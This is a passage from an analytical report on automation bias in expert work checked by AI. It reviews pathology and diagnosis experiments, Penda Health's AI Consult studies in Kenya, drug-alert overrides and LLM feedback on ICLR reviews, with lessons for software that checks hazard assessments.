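The results look worse when the estimates are turned into decisions. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches were corrections and 38 were negative consultations (7% of all estimates made with AI). Estimates can thus be closer to the truth on average with AI advice even when more of the switches across a threshold are wrong than right. The same could happen with the thresholds for risk priority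 numbers.

The 7% is hard to interpret. It understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, where negative consultation was impossible. But it also counts some changes that the AI probably did not cause. Someone who estimates 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

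*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of deposits in the neck arteries, found a similar rate of negative consultations. Of 800 readings by junior physicians, 33 (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it. But the AI cut the juniors' most common mistake from 88 readings to 21. Similar rates of negative consultations can therefore occur with a large benefit or with none, depending on how many mistakes the AI corrects.

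The pathology experiment also differs from a true second-pass check in its order of work. In the second session, the experts made a new estimate while looking at the AI's figure, and they are unlikely to have remembered their estimates for each image from two weeks earlier. In practice, they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. By contrast, an engineer who receives comments on a draft still has the draft and can defend it.

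To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues used the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. People usually move about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and as good as their own estimate. A regression on the experts' estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first figure and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert whose first figure is 20% and who then sees 40% from the AI would therefore end up slightly below 30%, on the other side of the line.

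The regression probably exaggerates the AI's influence. The AI's figure and the expert's second reading of the image both reflect the true percentage, so they would be correlated even if the expert had ignored the AI.

Time pressure did not increase the number of negative consultations, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases this could be chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, since a related measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Experts with more years of experience relied on it less. The countdown imperfectly imitates a laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

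### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o available. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group read them.

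Physicians who received erroneous AI advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped.

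Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that these physicians might have done just as badly if the same wrong diagnoses had come from another source, such as a textbook or a colleague. In that case, the trial shows the effect of misinformation in general rather than of automation in particular. In an earlier experiment that supports this objection, *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. The physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whichever label it had.

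The objection is right that the trial can't show that physicians trusted the advice more because it came from a machine, since it did not compare the AI with any other source. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that correct ones would have given.

However, whether a colleague's mistakes would have been as persuasive matters little to someone deciding whether to use a checker, because the wrong suggestions still get into the assessment. A checker can also repeat one mistake in every document it reviews, while a single colleague reviews far fewer. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because teaching people to distrust machines won't help much if their real difficulty is telling good advice from bad.

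### Warning physicians about particular answers

In a later trial, the same team tried to make the bad advice easier to recognise (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating averaged those of three language models from different families.

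The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That difference is about half the gap between right and wrong advice in the earlier trial, although that trial used a different AI and different physicians.

Qazi and colleagues call this a behavioural nudge, but besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light gives them new information about which recommendations are likely to be wrong. Physicians could have improved by thinking harder about the doubtful cases or simply by trusting the three other models. The trial also can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the case ratings, because physicians saw them together.

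For hazard assessments, a second model could similarly rate each of the checker's suggestions before the engineer sees them. It would probably be less effective against natural errors than against planted ones. An error that researchers insert into one model's answer is unlikely to appear in another's, but models trained on similar data may make the same natural mistake, so the second model may approve it.

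### Learning from results that contradict the AI

People might eventually learn to distrust a bad adviser by seeing outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an unusually good opportunity to do so. In their first experiment, 105 physicians, with an average of 13 years' experience, decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

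Whether or not patients were labelled as highly sensitive to the drug, 70% recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians still gave it more often to patients labelled as highly sensitive, and Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

Acting on the labels made them look correct. Suppose a physician treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 12 of the 30 others. On average, 18 patients in the first group and 12 in the second will recover. The label seems to have predicted recovery, but it only influenced who got the drug. To notice this, the physician has to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which are 70% in both groups.

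A checker that rates parts of a plant as high or low risk could seem accurate in the same way, even if its ratings were arbitrary, because engineers would search the high-risk parts more thoroughly and find more hazards there. Engineers get so little feedback on their work that they would find this even harder to discover than the physicians did. One protection would be to search a few parts thoroughly regardless of their rating and compare the number of hazards found for the same effort.

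## AI Consult: automatic checks of clinicians' notes in Kenya

The participants in these trials worked on written, recorded or imaginary cases, so their answers didn't affect any patient's treatment. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during real visits since 2024. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Studies of AI Consult report which of its comments the clinicians acted on and how their patients fared.

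### The first version waited for a request

To use the first version, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a kind of feedback, such as a full consultation or a short summary. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported about 60%, perhaps because it counted later months. Some clinicians asked for advice only when a case seemed complex or unclear, so the tool could not catch mistakes they made with confidence. Obong’o and colleagues recommended finding an alternative to making clinicians ask.

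For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had requested the full consultation. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits, even though the advice was mostly good. Only 3.4% of responses contained made-up or inaccurate content, such as reading "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

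Clinicians also seemed to follow harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. The physicians found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, and the clinician's changes reduced the risk in 118 of these (22%). In another 362 cases, the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept the risky plan. By contrast, 67 of the model's 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes, although follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

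This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two percentages partly measure effort. When the researchers re-examined the most serious of the harmful recommendations, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to follow good advice. Effort also mattered in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, where people corrected fewer values when correcting took more work.

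### What happens when a clinician leaves a field

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025 that runs without a request:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medications.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends GPT-4o the notes so far, without the patient's identity. The prompt adds a summary of the relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of what deserves each colour.
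3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician keeps the entry or changes it. A change starts another check, which may turn a red result yellow or green.

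OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not mention the anaemia, and the clinician added it. As with the missing reverse flow in the pump example, the evidence was already in the documents and the expert had not acted on it.

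Clinicians fill in each field before AI Consult checks it, but by the time they write a diagnosis, they may already have read its comments on the patient's history. HAZOP software could likewise check each row as the engineer finishes it. The engineer would get comments while the reasoning was still fresh, but the later rows would no longer show what the engineer could have found alone. Waiting until the whole draft is finished keeps the engineer's search independent.

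### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Checking after each field solved this problem but could set off a loop of alerts. If a red alert about one field popped up while the clinician was typing in the next, acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the field being typed in. The model then checked the half-written entry and produced another red alert. Engineers found this loop in testing and removed it.

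Even a well-timed alert was useless to clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. Penda coached these clinicians to write them during the visit, which was a major change for some.

The prompt defines the threshold for each colour and gives worked examples. Penda decided that missing vital signs should always produce a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but satisfying all of them would have required clinicians to change drastically how they took notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take. The aim was to avoid alert fatigue, a familiar problem with prescribing software.

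Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was on its way. The tick may do harm too, since people can easily read it as approval. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour of each check with independent physicians' ratings of the same visit:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in testing |
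|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about testing. Even when the treatment check ended green, the physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits. A clinician who skips a second look because of the tick is in the same position as the engineer who got three comments back and never walked round the drum. In a hazard review, a message that the check has finished would let people stop waiting without suggesting that the draft is sound.

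### Errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", in which the model checked the notes but nobody saw the results. This let the researchers count the alerts those clinicians would have received.

The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the size of the AI group as 20,859, while the paper gives 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

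A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from these visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI group, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | First month | From 1 March, with active rollout |
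|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, the figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so if the panel's standard was fair, many errors remained despite the check.

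However, when two physicians on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only slightly to moderately better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The physicians didn't know which group a visit came from, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious worry is that they saw only the notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study), and a physician may rate a fuller note more highly even if the patient received the same care.

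OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### What changed with active rollout

Penda's main measure of uptake was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one field was still red at its last check. At the start it was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so the alerts were making little difference. In March, Penda began to promote the tool actively. Respected colleagues explained its strengths and limits, and clinicians received personal coaching and learned how their own rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed around 40% in the other.

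Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout for the larger effect on errors after February. The rollout probably helped, but Penda had also spent the first month speeding up the software and adjusting the thresholds, so the study can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the rollout. The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in treatment errors, and a higher one for diagnostic errors.

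Ranking people by their left-in-red rate also rewards them for clearing alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct. A clinician who correctly rejects a red alert leaves the visit in red and ranks lower. In a hazard review, the same measure would pressure an engineer to delete the low-flow switch because of a bypass that no longer exists. A fairer measure would count an alert as resolved if the engineer had recorded a good reason for rejecting it.

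The share of visits in which the first check of any field was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, in the AI group, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. This is plausible, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to keep the pop-up from appearing. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, and it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 12.7% found by physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written under a language model's supervision may score especially well with another language model.

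Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks.

### Two deaths and the alerts that preceded them

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about those in the comparison group. One patient died in each group. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

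The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician had no access to the tool. In shadow mode, the model had raised red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

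So neither death is a confirmed case of a clinician reading an alert and dismissing it. Red alerts were also so common that many bad outcomes would have followed one by coincidence. These two cases are more persuasive than a coincidental alert would be, because the recommended checks fitted the patients' symptoms. However, the reviewers knew how each case had ended when they judged whether the advice would have helped.

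The reports also include three examples of shared blind spots in the AI group, in which the clinician made a mistake and the tool failed to suggest anything safer. One of these patients received a drug that doctors should not prescribe in the first three months of pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm.

### The randomised trial

The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, as did 4.3% in the comparison group, but about 60% of patients had not responded to the follow-up call.

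*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial that mainly measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

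Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI Consult. However, the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The two odds ratios can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

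| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI at each clinic but higher with AI overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic mostly removes the problem by comparing patients at the same clinic.

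The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but a result that changes direction with the analysis deserves some caution. Agweyu and colleagues note that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. However, the 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with AI Consult.

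### Why better notes did not lead to measurably better outcomes

Experts also rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, for the treatment plan and for completeness. These differences were highly significant, unlike the difference in treatment failure.

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of these failures, as the earlier study found for treatment errors in general, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. According to a standard formula, with the trial's other assumptions unchanged, a trial would need about 150,000 patients to detect that fall reliably. Bilal Mateen, one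 of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. The software let clinicians copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, and a better written plan doesn't always change the treatment. Measures of what clinicians did changed little. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children, although some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 cents per patient, which was more than the 4 cents the model cost.

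Treatment failure is also an imprecise measure of care. Many patients with a cold recover whatever treatment they receive, while untreated high blood pressure may do no visible damage for years. Patients' behaviour can also make good care look bad. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had received the medicines they wanted. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may therefore see the patient return.

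The trial's control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just used the tool for 11 weeks. If they learned from it, as Korom and colleagues believe, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

Researchers who test a checker for hazard assessments will find it even harder to link documents to outcomes. Serious accidents at any one plant are much rarer than 2 in 100, and adding a row about reverse flow to an assessment protects people only once someone fits a non-return valve. Researchers could instead record whether the plant made the changes the improved assessment recommended, which would take months, whereas tracking accidents would take decades.

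### Which red alerts clinicians followed

The trial's most useful data for second-pass checks concern 1,000 red alerts. The expert panel judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A diagram in the trial's report gives the number for each combination, which makes it possible to calculate separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice:

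| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians rejected 22% of the good advice (206 of 918 alerts) and 40% of the bad advice (17 of 42), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they followed 60% of the bad advice at least partly, and they fully followed about a fifth of the alerts of each kind. The percentages for bad advice are rough because only 42 alerts gave it.

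Clinicians rejected good advice 206 times and followed bad advice at least partly 25 times. The difference is mainly because they received so little bad advice.

GPT-4o was also one of the models that wrote HAZOP worksheets in which at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. The two figures measure different things, since advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed. The tasks also differ, because Penda's clinicians mostly treat common illnesses, the prompt contained the relevant guidelines, and a red alert appeared only when the model found something serious in a clinician's notes. The comparison gives some support to the idea that a model makes better suggestions when it comments on gaps than when it fills in a whole worksheet.

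The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified, and concluded that 71.6% were not. The diagram shows that clinicians had partly followed the advice in 487 of these 716 unjustified decisions and rejected it outright in only 214. The panel's standard was in practice close to full compliance, since it considered 92% of full acceptances justified but just 15% of partial ones and 8% of rejections.

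It is unclear whether that standard was fair, because the panel worked from the records and couldn't examine the patients as the clinicians could. A clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. If other clinicians have the same experience, many of the alerts they didn't fully follow were correct but not worth acting on.

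Njeri also described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, which she thought was a cold. A yellow alert came up with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Clinicians don't have to read yellow alerts, and the panel reviewed only red ones, so nobody knows how many warnings like this clinicians never opened.

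The data can't show how many negative consultations there were, either, because they don't include a rating of the original entries. They also don't show which parts of an alert clinicians left out when they followed only some of it. A clinician who added a missing diagnosis but skipped an unavailable test counts the same as one who did the reverse.

Software for hazard reviews could avoid that last problem by putting only one change in each comment. "Add reverse flow" and "fit a non-return valve" would be separate suggestions. An engineer who accepted the hazard but preferred a different safeguard would leave a clear record of both decisions.

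## Drug alerts and peer-review feedback: which automated comments experts accept

Many of the clinicians in Kenya only partly followed a red alert. When the judgement is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice to measure how much of the advice a person takes, as in the pathology experiment. The weight of advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate.

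Suppose the engineer with the solvent pump estimates that the low-flow switch will fail 0.01 times a year, or once a century. The checker's estimate is 0.1 times a year, and the engineer settles on 0.03. The weight of advice is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.1 − 0.01), or 0.22, so the engineer has moved 22% of the way to the checker's estimate.

That answer depends on the units. Expressed as years between failures, the same three judgements are 100, 10 and 33, which gives a weight of 0.74. On a logarithmic scale the weight is 0.48. The logarithmic scale probably suits failure frequencies best, since engineers often sort them into bands a factor of ten apart. Anyone who measures how engineers respond to a checker should choose the scale before looking at the data.

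### How far people move towards advice

In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 data sets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. The true average may be lower, because studies that found small weights may have gone unpublished and researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero instead of as a negative number.

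People give more weight to advice when they have heard good things about the adviser. The weight was 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that only the perceived quality of the advice, not its actual accuracy, had an independent effect. Their conclusion about accuracy is poorly supported. Accuracy did predict the weight when they tested it alone, but they left it out of the combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results.

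With a neutral adviser, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer. A checker may therefore have more influence on an engineer's estimate of a failure frequency than on something the engineer can look up.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible reasons why people discount advice. They may anchor on their first estimate, or they may know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If the second explanation is right, experts will accept more suggestions from a checker that gives its reasons, probably including more of the wrong ones.

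Experts seem to discount advice even more. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals to estimate a person's weight from a photograph and to forecast three events. The professionals gave less weight than the online workers to advice from both people and an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate.

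Three events are not much evidence about accuracy, though. One question was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, but a government imposed such sanctions on 29 December. People who ignored the advice may have done better on that question.

Physicians can be sceptical of AI in particular. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, had 372 Danish primary care physicians judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw the result as an AI prediction and others as an ordinary dipstick test, with the same accuracy. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI.

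In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, but they also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Persuading experts to use AI more would therefore not solve the problem alone. Suppose an engineer and a checker estimate a failure frequency equally well. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both relied on the same old drawing, averaging reduces the variance by only 20%. In that case, the checker's agreement should make the engineer only slightly more confident.

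### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers disagree about whether people undervalue advice because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a human's forecasts and a statistical model's, with a bonus for accuracy. In one, 361 people used business students' applications to forecast how successful the students had been. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the right answer after each.

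People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment. Of the participants who saw the model and a human side by side, 83% saw the model do better, but the group as a whole still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

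Logg and colleagues found the reverse, which they call algorithm appreciation. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds". They gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. In a later experiment, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

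Logg and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any forecasts.

Whether people accept automated advice also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, and by a wider margin. Engineers may well feel that their plant needs individual treatment, especially if the checker was never given a current drawing of it.

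An engineer who knows the plant will spot some wrong comments immediately, and the false alarm about overfilling the tank could then lead the engineer to dismiss the correct comment about reverse flow. But the online workers who checked emissions figures did not become more suspicious after three wrong values at the start, probably because nobody told them the values were wrong. So people can keep trusting a checker more than they should when its mistakes are hard to notice.

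### Drug alerts

Hospitals have long experience with automated comments that experts mostly reject. When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's allergies and other drugs and displays an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. This is human-first work, though the software usually applies fixed rules. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how often doctors override alerts, why they do so, and whether the overrides are justified.

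*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes an extreme case at two Saudi hospitals, where about 5.1 million prescriptions produced 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the software displayed 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason.

Reviewers then judged 307 of the alerts. They most often considered overrides inappropriate when the alert was for a drug allergy, where a mistake can cause reactions from hives to anaphylactic shock. That fits alert fatigue, though these figures alone can't show why the prescribers dismissed the warnings.

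Doctors seem to accept more alerts when unimportant ones are screened out. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers American primary care practices that kept clinically unimportant drug interaction alerts to a minimum. Over three years, the software produced 24,849 alerts and doctors accepted 40% of them, compared with 5% in the Saudi hospitals. Screening can't explain the whole difference, because the Saudi figure includes inpatients and many other types of alert.

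Reviewers also examined 496 overrides by the 62 American providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. An override may be appropriate if, for example, the doctor knows about the drug interaction and is already monitoring the patient. Most of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

If the same share held for all overrides, doctors were right to override about 41% of the alerts and wrong to override about 19%. These estimates are rough because the doctors who overrode alerts most often may not be typical. The reviewers also did not assess the 40% of alerts that doctors accepted, some of which may have led doctors to withdraw drugs that patients needed.

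Another way to reduce interruptions is to keep all the alerts but interrupt the user only for serious ones. Penda's AI Consult, which checks prescriptions among other things, does this by colour-coding them. This depends on ranking the alerts correctly. In the car benchmark, language models often gave serious hazards the lowest rating, so a hazard checker that sorted comments by its own severity ratings could hide the most important ones. Sorting them by type would be safer, for example by putting all comments about missing safeguards near the top.

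### Automated comments on ICLR reviews

Peer review resembles hazard assessment more closely than prescribing does, because a reviewer studies a technical document and writes a structured judgement of what is wrong with it, without a known correct answer to check it against. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of automated comments on reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

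They randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups, in which they selected none, half or all of the reviews for comments. A selected review went through these steps:

1. The reviewer wrote the review and submitted it.
2. An hour later, software sent the review and the paper to Claude Sonnet 3.5, without the reviewer's scores.
3. Two separate calls to the model drafted comments. Further calls merged the two lists, removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and formatted the rest.
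4. Automated tests checked that the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If they failed, the software started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.
5. The reviewer received the comments privately, knew that a language model had written them, and could revise the review or ignore them.

The model could comment only to request specifics when a criticism was vague, to point to a passage in the paper that answered a reviewer's question, or to object to unprofessional language. It could not propose new criticisms. It had to quote the relevant passage to claim that a reviewer had misread the paper, and it rarely made such claims. Most comments were requests for more detail.

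These limits probably prevented more false comments than the tests in step 4 did, because a comment that asks someone to be more specific is unlikely to be badly wrong, and none of the tests checked whether a comment was true.

Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received comments, usually three or four each. The system classified another 2,692 as needing none, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the tests. These last two groups make up 15.7% of the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues give the figure as 7.9%, which is actually the groups' share of all 44,831 reviews at the conference.

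### How reviewers responded

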